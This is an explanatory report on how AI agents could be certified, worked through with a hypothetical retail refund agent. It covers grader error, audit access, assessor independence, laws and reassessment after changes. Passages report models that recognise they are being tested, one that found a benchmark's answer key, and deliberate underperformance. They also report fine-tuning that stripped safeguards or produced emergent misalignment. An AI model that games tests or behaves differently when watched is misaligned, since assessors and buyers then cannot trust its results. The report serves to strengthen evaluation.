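The grader flags 3% of conversations, but the estimated true failure rate is about 1.1%. In 10,000 conversations there would be about 114 failures, and the grader would catch 102 of them. It would also flag 198 of the 9,886 good conversations, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. This correction for grader error dates from 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in the same form.

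The grader's error rates are estimates, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this. If the grader has assessed 5,000 conversations, and people measured its error rates on 100 known failures and 500 known good outputs, their formula gives a 95% interval for the agent's failure rate of zero to about 2.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the 2% false-flag rate, so checking more good outputs would narrow the interval far more than checking more failures. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to decide how many of each to check.

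The correction becomes unreliable when the grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the denominator is then close to zero, so a small measurement error can change the result greatly. The paper also warns that reusing a grader's error rates for another model assumes the grader behaves the same way with both. A grader that people checked on the help-desk assistant should therefore be checked again on the refund agent.

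A report of no failures can be very misleading when a model does the grading. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), model graders caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that occurred in agents handling real transactions. A 0% failure rate from such a grader therefore sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people also check separately.

For a limit as low as 0.1%, the grader works better as a filter, with people reading everything it flags. This removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. If the grader misses one failure in ten, the assessor needs about 3,330 clean conversations instead of 3,000. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, in case the grader misses more than expected.

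### The effect of the test setup

Kaur points out that changing the test procedure can change the measured failure rate even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might solve every puzzle in a reasoning test with a setup adapted to it, but only 70% of them with the standard setup. Both scores are valid, but the adapted setup gives better evidence of what the model can do with suitable support, while the standard one is fairer for comparing it with other models.

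A certification scheme needs two kinds of test setup. Tests for dangerous capabilities need one that draws out at least as much capability as a likely misuser's setup would, as in the EU's Code of Practice. Tests of the refund agent's error rate need the configuration the retailer runs, not one the applicant has tuned for the test.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to score a model on a multiple-choice question: by the probability it assigns to each option, or by the answer it writes. The same model can get different scores from each method, so a pass mark is meaningless unless the scheme also specifies how to score.

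### Leaked questions and recognised tests

If a test question appears in a model's training data, the model may answer it correctly from memory. Leaks can also be indirect. An early version of a study of pneumonia detection randomly divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients between training and testing. Many patients appeared in both sets, so the model could recognise the patient instead of the disease. Measured performance fell when the researchers kept each patient's X-rays in a single set. A refund agent's score could be inflated in the same way if its builder tuned it on one half of a batch of customer complaints and the assessor tested it on the other half.

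Agents with web access can look up the answers during a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and then found the answer key. A scheme should keep its questions private, replace them regularly and read the records of suspiciously good runs.

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the questions are new. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall.

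Models don't always mention what they have noticed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore uses two measures: how often a model mentions a test unprompted, and how well it identifies one when asked. The two can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the institute's figures for two successive Claude models:

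| Model | Identified the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

An assessor who only counted mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In some experiments, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In others, with open-weight reasoning models, it made little difference to their answers. Recognition can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being watched or recklessly because it thinks the situation isn't real. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the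 test.

Refusing every certificate because systems may recognize tests would be excessive. Recognition is a serious problem for tests of deception, but it matters less for errors such as misreading a returns policy, which are usually unintentional. Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores next to safety results, and a certification scheme could require this. It could also require realistic tests, with ordinary names, typing errors and shoppers who change their minds.

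### The TÜV AUSTRIA method

TÜV AUSTRIA, a technical inspection company, has built a certification method around random sampling. The primary paper is Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. It criticised the draft EU AI Act for demanding a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. The alternative has three parts:

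1. A definition of the domain of use that is precise enough for someone to draw random samples from it.
2. Minimum performance requirements, based on the risks.
3. A statistical test of those requirements on independent random samples.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) explains how TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners apply this. The domain definition must describe the intended use, the technical requirements for inputs and the procedure for drawing a sample. For the refund agent, the intended use would be handling English-language questions about returns at one shop, and the inputs would be text typed into the shop's website. The sample could be drawn at random from the past three months of conversations.

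How the assessor samples cases can decide whether a system passes. Suppose 5% of refunds go to gift cards, and the agent sends 1% of those to the wrong person but makes no other mistakes. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, so it would meet a 0.1% limit even though its failure rate on gift-card refunds is ten times that limit. The assessor can prevent this by sampling gift-card refunds separately and giving them their own limit.

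Whether a system passes also depends on the number of samples. In the white paper's example, a system must be right more than 90% of the time. If it gets 94 of 100 cases right, it does not pass, because a system with a true accuracy of only 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. If it gets 188 of 200 right, also 94%, that chance falls to about 3% and the system passes.

Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that once a certificate has commercial value, nobody can be sure that developers have not learned something about a fixed set. They recommend that the assessor draw new samples after training has finished. This is expensive, but it deals with leaks better than secrecy alone.

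The method suits narrow products best. A chatbot that anyone can ask about anything has no natural domain to sample from. Nessler and colleagues think assessors can still test its responses to typical first prompts, which could be a certifiable domain. But users who dislike an answer rephrase the question until they get what they want. Nessler and colleagues regard this as a form of attack, whose outcome random sampling cannot predict. A foundation model could therefore hold certificates for stated tasks, such as answering a user's first question about tax, but those certificates together would not certify the model as a whole.

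The method is hard to apply even to the refund agent. Before launch, the agent has no conversations to sample, and people may write differently to a human clerk than to an agent. Testers also can't simply replay a recorded conversation, because the shopper's second message depends on the agent's first reply. They can use another model to play the shopper, as Li, Ko and colleagues did, but those simulated customers were always cooperative. The random sample then comes from simulated conversations, so someone has to check that the simulator resembles real shoppers.

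TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture between TÜV AUSTRIA and two research partners, was offering certification under the scheme in September 2026, according to its announcement in pressetext's *Vertrauenswürdige KI*. The white paper stated in 2025 that the approach was not part of an accredited scheme.

### Absolute and relative pass marks

An absolute pass mark sets a fixed limit, such as wrong payments in no more than 0.1% of conversations. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a public authority choose the acceptable failure probability and the developer then prove statistically that its system does not exceed that probability. The paper applies this to automatic emergency braking and leaves general-purpose models as an open problem.

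Buyers can compare products against an absolute mark, but somebody has to justify the number. For the refund agent, the possible loss is a good starting point for doing so. At 1,000 refunds a day, a limit of 0.1% allows an average of one wrong payment a day, which costs at most $200. The confidence level is also part of the pass mark, because at 99% confidence the same limit requires about 4,600 clean tests instead of 3,000.

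A single pass mark for every kind of system is likely to be too lenient for some. In Raza and colleagues' framework, an agent gets the lowest safety grade if its rate of unsafe actions is 20% or more. An agent with a rate of 19% would avoid that automatic penalty, which is alarming if the unsafe action is a payment.

A pass mark can be set relative to human performance, so that an agent passes if it does at least as well as the clerks it replaces. This seems fair to the agent, but the assessor has to test the clerks on the same cases, and on enough of them to get a reliable error rate. Careless clerks would also make the standard easy to meet. Even at the same error rate, the agent may cause larger losses, because a trick that fools it can work in every conversation until somebody notices, while a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

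The third option is to require the product to do no worse than its earlier version. This is useful for catching a bad update, although comparing two versions takes more tests than setting a bound for one. It is a weak basis for a first certificate, because a poor product can pass by being slightly better than before. A series of declines, each too small to detect, could also add up to a large one.

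The certificate should therefore rest on absolute limits, with the relative results as additional information. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs and keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. For the refund agent, the scheme might set these:

| Failure | Test | Failures allowed | What a pass rules out, with 95% confidence |
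|---|---|---|---|
| More than $200 paid on one order | Requests sent directly to the payment software | None | Not a statistical test; assessors also inspect the code |
| Wrong payment in ordinary use | 4,740 sampled conversations | 1 | A rate above 0.1% |
| False statement about the returns policy | 850 sampled conversations, read by people | 10 | A rate above 2% |
| Wrong payment caused by an attacker | 29 independent campaigns | None | Success in more than 10% of similar campaigns |

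The last row is the least reassuring, because even if all 29 skilled attackers failed, the result would still be compatible with one campaign in ten succeeding. Running more campaigns would lower that figure slowly and at great expense, so capping the total the agent can pay out in a day would probably protect the retailer better.

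## Choosing assessors and giving them access

The refund agent's test plan needs skilled attackers for 29 campaigns and people to read 850 conversations. If the software firm chooses these assessors, pays them and gives them access to the system with no outside control, a retailer has good reason to doubt the result.

### Who does what

A sound scheme divides the work so that nobody has to check their own part of it:

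| Role | Work | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Writes the requirements and pass marks | ISO/IEC 17067 for product schemes, with ISO/IEC 42007 to follow for AI |
| Testing laboratory | Runs the tests and reports the results | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Product certification body | Reviews the results and decides on the certificate | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certification body | Audits the organisation and decides on its certificate | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
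| Accreditation body | Checks that laboratories and certification bodies are competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 |

A retailers' association might own the scheme for the refund agent. The laboratory would count the wrong payments, and the certification body would compare the count with the pass mark. ISO/IEC 17065 allows one company to do both jobs, but whoever decides on the certificate can't have taken part in the evaluation. The certification body also may not act as a consultant to its clients, because it would be judging its own advice.

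ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for management-system auditors, including what they must know about AI. A body accredited under it has shown that it can examine policies, risk assessments and records, but not that it can write thousands of realistic conversations, measure a grading model's error rate or trick an agent into paying a thief. For example, BSI's accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 audits are not evidence for or against the quality of its tests of adapted language models.

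Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is closer to what a buyer needs, because it covers particular kinds of test. The laboratory has to validate its methods and account for the uncertainty in its results. An accreditation body could also send several laboratories the same refund agent with known flaws and compare what they find. A laboratory that missed most of the flaws would not be fit to test the real agent.

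### What assessors can check with each kind of access

A tester who can use only the shop's website can count wrong answers but cannot tell whether the prompt or the payment software enforces the $200 limit. Access matters even more for the underlying model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes many kinds of access that a developer can give. The table matches the main kinds to the requirements proposed earlier.

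| Access | What assessors can check | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Refusals, guessing and resistance to repeated requests | Whether the model or a filter refused |
| Special API access, with filters off and several model versions | Dangerous capabilities, and how much the filters reduce them | A model that underperforms on purpose |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer set its limits before testing, and when it reported incidents | Staff who ignore the documents |
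| Staff interviews | How the developer reached a release decision and who objected | Problems that staff conceal or don't know about |
| Model internals | Some signs of deliberate underperformance, and whether the model in service is the one tested | Other models that the developer has not disclosed |
| Training data and computing records | Where the data came from, and whether there were undisclosed training runs | Falsified records |

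The software firm can give assessors its prompt, code, logs and a test copy of the payment software, but not the model's internals, which it doesn't have.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. This is stricter than the Milan scheme, which lets assessors leave out whatever they cannot examine. But the software firm cannot force the model's developer to cooperate, so that conclusion should go on the developer's record rather than the refund agent's.

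An assessor could leak a developer's weights or carry its ideas to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest having assessors use monitored computers, having them work on the developer's premises, and splitting sensitive material among several of them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that runs a test inside protected hardware, so that neither the developer nor the assessor sees the other's confidential material. So far they have used it only on small systems that are not in commercial service.

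The assessors need secrecy too, so the developer should not be able to watch the tests.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of frontier developers. Some of the paper's co-authors work for AIUC, UL Solutions and other organisations that carry out assessments, and would gain from more demand for them. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

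| Level | Time and access | Example of a finding | What could still be wrong | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; special API access, selected documents | No sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Practice differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some internals, incident records, interviews across the company | The developer followed its release rules, and its test results hold up | Hidden training runs or careful fraud | $1 million or more |
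| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models and relevant records | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | The developer kept an agreement even if it had tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

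The level describes confidence in the findings, so a developer could receive a high-assurance report that its safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They define a frontier developer as one whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

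These audits cover the whole company, because an auditor who examined only the flagship model might miss an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The levels therefore suit requirements on a developer's conduct, but they do not replace a product certificate.

The proposal does not cover firms that only build on someone else's model, although Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. If assessors applied that condition strictly, few agents would have a fully credible certificate. A less strict rule would require the refund agent's certificate to state the level and date of the model developer's last audit, or "none" if there has not been one.

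Frontier prices would be too high for auditing the agent itself. Its 0.1% limit allows an average of one wrong payment a day, which would cost the retailer at most $73,000 a year. The cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost as much as four years of those losses. Unlike one-off audits, an industry scheme can spread the cost of creating tests and simulated shoppers over many similar agents.

### The dispute over AIUC's independence

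AIUC writes its standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, which are roles that a sound scheme keeps apart. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, summarises two critics. The security researcher Zack Korman objects that AIUC also underwrites the insurance that goes with the certificate, and sees a conflict of interest at every stage. Mike Kim, who runs the AI governance consultancy Mycroft.io, considers AIUC-1 suitable for agents but thinks every buyer should know that the certifier and the insurer are the same entity.

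Insurance income could make AIUC either more lenient or stricter about certifying agents. According to Mindgard, AIUC earns commission and contingent commission on policies from a partner insurer. Ordinary commission rises with sales, which gives AIUC a reason to certify more agents. Contingent commission usually depends on results such as low claims, which gives it a reason to turn bad agents away. Which incentive is stronger depends on the contract, which AIUC could publish.

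AIUC does not appear to have answered either critic directly. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC argued that a financial institution's important AI deployments should be reviewed by "functionally independent" staff, or by qualified outsiders if the institution lacks independence or skill. The principle is sensible, but it concerns AIUC's customers and does not explain what separates AIUC's own testers from its insurance business.

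Outside auditors are a partial safeguard, because they provide evidence on an applicant's controls that doesn't come from AIUC. But the applicant chooses the auditor, and AIUC still runs the tests and makes the final decision. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps the applicant close gaps in its policies and technical controls before AIUC tests them. ISO/IEC 17065 would not allow a certification body to do both. The simplest remedy would be for AIUC to keep the standard and the insurance, and to hand the tests and the decision to accredited bodies that earn nothing from the insurance.

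### When the assessed company pays

Even if these roles were separated, the applicant would still pay for its own assessment, as applicants do in most certification. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers pick their auditors and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would risk its own capital.

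This argument works well for ordinary losses such as mistaken refunds. It is weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, since the insurer cannot lose more than it has. Brundage and colleagues add that some insurers already exclude harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk. The argument is also weak for AIUC, which earns commission while its partner carries the policies.

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but require them to disclose financial ties, earn their income from varied sources and wait before moving between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. For the refund agent, the scheme owner could collect a fixed fee before testing and assign the laboratory itself. The software firm would still bear the cost, but it could not choose a lenient laboratory.

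### European and British plans for assessors

The EU's Code of Practice expects developers of the most advanced models to use independent external evaluators, so someone must decide who qualifies. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop on 15 July 2026, where the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know both the subject, such as biology, and how to test models, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them.

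The response was positive, though participants wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its answers in October as current views that may change, so the workshop did not settle the criteria. A scoring system should set a separate minimum for independence, so that a team that depends on one developer for most of its income cannot make up for that with high marks for skill.

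The UK has concentrated on building an AI assurance profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK market, but found that independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of it and faced many barriers. The roadmap aimed to help these firms grow and make their work trustworthy.

The government has since set up a consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT. It has an initial one-year term to produce a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assessors need from companies. Its members include BSI, the national accreditation body UKAS and the National Physical Laboratory, which is setting up a centre for AI measurement. The members have the right expertise, but BSI will be helping to define the skills that its own assessors need.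 A voluntary code also gives assessors no right of access, so they will still need contracts or law to secure it.

### American laws and bills on verification organisations

Several American proposals would have a government approve private assessors, usually called *independent verification organisations*. By the start of December 2026, some states had acted, but Congress had not passed any of the federal bills.

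| Measure | Status | Who would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Governor signed it in July 2026 | Independent auditors, every year, for major frontier developers |
| California, SB 813 | Governor signed it in September 2026 | Verification organisations that the state designates; developers need not use them |
| California, AB 1405 | Governor signed it in September 2026 | From 2029, only registered auditors for audits of controls that state law requires |
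| Virginia, SB 384 and HB 797 | Governor signed them in April 2026 | Nobody yet; the law orders a study |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Legislature passed it in 2026 | Verification organisations, in a voluntary pilot |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Verification organisations |
| Federal MONITOR Act | Bill | Verification organisations, with government approval before release |
| Federal SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies |

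StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers the Illinois and California laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal texts. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for verification organisations, reports on the Virginia and Connecticut measures. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom also sponsored an early version of SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it.

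California's two laws focus more on the assessors than on what they assess. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating assessors. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two designated organisations could test similar agents against different requirements. They may charge the assessed company market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. In August legislators removed a planned commission and a duty to develop minimum safety standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed these changes but still called the framework premature.

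AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The weaker rule makes it easier to recruit auditors, but it lets them start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an earlier federal draft, from June 2026, that would have given verification organisations a much tougher role. They would have had to notify the US Attorney General if a frontier model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. Such a duty makes a report harder to suppress. It could also make developers more guarded in interviews, so the law would need to guarantee access as well.

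AI companies need assessors before the rules for choosing them are in place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline is part of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and the companies accepted it only four weeks before it was due.

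Few people have the skills for this work, and many of those who do have worked for the developers. Strict rules on past employment would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues propose teams of specialist subcontractors under one lead auditor, and an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities. A biologist could then test whether a model gives help with weapons without also being an expert on payment fraud. People with experience of retail fraud may be more useful than another machine-learning engineer for assessing an agent like the refund agent, and they are easier to find.

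### When a certified system does harm

Suppose the refund agent is certified and then pays thieves $100,000 in a weekend. The retailer could try to sue the certification body, although the certification body's contract is with the software firm. Courts have disagreed about similar claims. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland failed in 2017, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent.

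The 2025 version of SB 813 that the Judiciary Committee analysed would have protected developers of certified AI from claims for injury and property damage. The final law gives no such protection, and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. This is a better rule, because a developer with full immunity would have less reason to fix a danger that the assessors had missed.

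Assessors need some protection too, or few would take on dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith auditors who follow established practice, while ensuring that victims still have someone to sue. A certification body should be liable if it skipped the attack tests or ignored a failed one, but not for every wrong payment, since the scheme's pass mark allows some.

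## Deciding which changes need a new assessment

A week after the refund agent is certified, the software firm rewrites two sentences of its system prompt to make it sound friendlier. Nobody has assessed the new version. Cancelling the certificate after every such edit will lead the firm to stop improving its product or stop reporting its edits, but if edits never cancel the certificate, the agent in use will soon differ from the one that was assessed.

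The 2024 draft of the ISO/IEC guidance has a clause on patches and updates, but it contains only a note that begins "Not sure how to tackle this." The draft suggests that whether a change needs a new assessment is "a matter of degree" and raises the option of leaving the rule to each scheme owner. It also raises the option of keeping a certificate valid indefinitely unless the system gets worse, which would only work if somebody kept checking. The August 2026 draft is not final either, so anyone setting up a scheme now needs their own rule.

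### What can change, and who controls it

| What can change | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model developer | The developer trains the model further and releases it as a new version |
| The model behind an unchanged name | Model developer | The developer starts sending some requests to a cheaper model |
| System prompt | Software firm | Two friendlier sentences |
| Filters | Software firm or model developer | A filter starts blocking questions about kitchen knives |
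| Retrieval data | Retailer | The returns period goes from 30 days to 60 |
| Memory | Software firm, then the shoppers who fill it | The agent starts to remember earlier conversations |
| Tools | Software firm, and whoever supplies the tool | The order lookup starts to return phone numbers |
| Permissions | Software firm and retailer | The refund limit goes up |
| The use itself | Retailer and its shoppers | After Christmas, people return gifts that somebody else bought |

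In the last row, the software hasn't changed. But a person returning a gift may not know the order number or the buyer's email address, so the agent has to identify people in situations the testers may have barely covered.

A change to one system can also cause failures in another that uses its output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank, describes a hospital with AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its supplier makes it more accurate by recalibrating it on newer data. Two others, which advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds on the ward, use that risk score as an input. Their suppliers validated them on the old scores, so both may now perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

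### Four existing rules

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification* of a high-risk system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the definition, which covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The duty applies even if the system stays with its current user, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*.

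The European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes in the algorithm and performance of systems that keep learning after release from a new assessment, if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

The refund agent is not high-risk, so this rule does not bind the software firm, but a voluntary scheme could copy it. A new model version would then need a new assessment if it affected compliance and the firm had not planned for it in the first assessment. CERRE reaches a similar conclusion about a recruiting tool whose vendor swaps the underlying model. It adds that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. If the software firm could write "future improvements to the model" into its plan, hardly any update would trigger the rule. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

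Under a separate EU rule, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Freshfields explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission assumes it does above that threshold. If modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

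Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, uses far less computation than this. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/550,000 of the threshold for a systemic-risk model.

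The threshold also doesn't apply to the original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by that developer is always part of the same model's life cycle, so its update to the refund agent's model would never count as a new model, however differently the model behaved. The threshold is a workable way to decide who must give documents to a regulator, but it is no use for deciding when a system needs a new assessment.

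The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get changes approved in advance by submitting a plan for them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes this as particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

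A plan for the refund agent could let the firm move to the same developer's next dated version once that version had passed a stated list of tests. The plan would not cover a switch to another developer's model. It also wouldn't help with an unannounced change, because the firm can't test a version before it goes into service if it doesn't know the version exists.

The Common Criteria have the most detailed rules because security products need constant patching. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that maintains the standard (CCDB), requires the developer to write an impact analysis that lists each change and the evidence it affects. The certifying authority then decides whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, the old certificate extends to the new version. If they are major, independent evaluators re-examine the product, reusing earlier results that still apply.

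CCDB's examples of minor changes include a new product name and, if the interface stays the same, new hardware underneath the product. A change to the security claims is major. Even an edit to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects, so the size of a change doesn't determine whether it is major. CCDB has since revised the document, and *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, refers to a version from February 2024.

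The EU has put the same division into law for its own Common Criteria scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a minor change as one that "does not adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate, and a major change as one that "may" do so. Doubtful cases are therefore major. New weights for an AI model would almost always be a major change, because nobody can inspect them and list what the model will do differently, whereas an engineer can often trace which functions a patch to ordinary code affects.

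| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Result for a new model version in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | A new assessment if compliance is affected, unless the first one planned for the update |
| Commission's compute threshold | Nothing; it settles who has a provider's duties | No new provider |
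| FDA change plan | A change outside the plan | No new application if the plan lists the update and the version passes its tests |
| Common Criteria | A change that may weaken the assurance | Re-evaluation, with reuse of old results |

A scheme for AI should borrow the treatment of doubtful cases from the Common Criteria and the advance plan from the FDA. It also needs an emergency procedure like the one in the EU's Common Criteria scheme, set out in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025). If the assessors have approved the certificate holder's patching procedure, the holder can fix a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product, but must submit the patch within five working days. Similarly, if thieves discover a phrase that makes the refund agent pay them, the firm should block it the same day and have the assessors test the new filter later.

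### How far behaviour moves after a small change

Several experiments have found that small changes can have large effects. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over those months, so a buyer could not have predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall.

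Fine-tuning can remove safeguards cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with harmful requests it had previously refused. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. This second result is more relevant to the software firm, which might innocently fine-tune a model on old customer conversations.

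Training can also change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

Small changes to a prompt can affect results just as much. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and one small model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points.

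All these models are old, and current ones may well be less sensitive to small changes. The researchers were also looking for large shifts, so their figures show how big the effect of a small change can be rather than its typical size. Still, an assessor can't exempt a change from a new assessment just because it is short.

### Seven changes to the refund agent

A change can lead to no action, a partial retest or a full reassessment. No action means the firm records the change and the certificate stands. In a partial retest, assessors repeat the tests that the change could affect and keep the other results. A full reassessment covers every requirement and ends in a new certificate, although assessors can reuse evidence about parts shown to be unchanged.

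| Change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a new name on the website, with the same prompt | No action | Nothing that the model or the payment software receives has changed |
| The payment software moves to new servers, with the same code and interface | No action | The firm's own check that the software still rejects a $250 refund is enough |
| The software firm rewords the prompt | Partial retest | Any answer could change, but the payment software still enforces the limit |
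| The returns period goes from 30 days to 60 | Partial retest | The correct answers have changed, and the agent may mix up the old and new rules |
| The firm moves to a new version of the model | Full reassessment | Every result that depends on the model's behaviour is out of date |
| The refund limit rises from $200 to $2,000 | Full reassessment | Possible losses are ten times as large, and clerks no longer see the refunds in between |
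| The agent gets a tool that can email any address | Full reassessment | It can now send customers' data to strangers, which no earlier test covered |

A firm doesn't need to act if only the model's name changes, but it needs a full reassessment if the model changes under the same name. A firm that discovers such a change should return to the certified version if the developer still offers it. Otherwise, it should treat the changed model as a new version and stop using the certificate until the assessors have finished.

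Raising the refund limit is the smallest edit in the table, a change to one number in the payment software. But the certificate's pass mark depended on the old number. It allows an average of one wrong payment a day, which used to cost at most $200 and could now cost $2,000. Keeping the same ceiling on average losses would require cutting the permitted error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, and showing that the agent meets that rate takes about 30,000 error-free conversations instead of 3,000. The higher limit would also attract more determined thieves, so the old attack campaigns are weak evidence.

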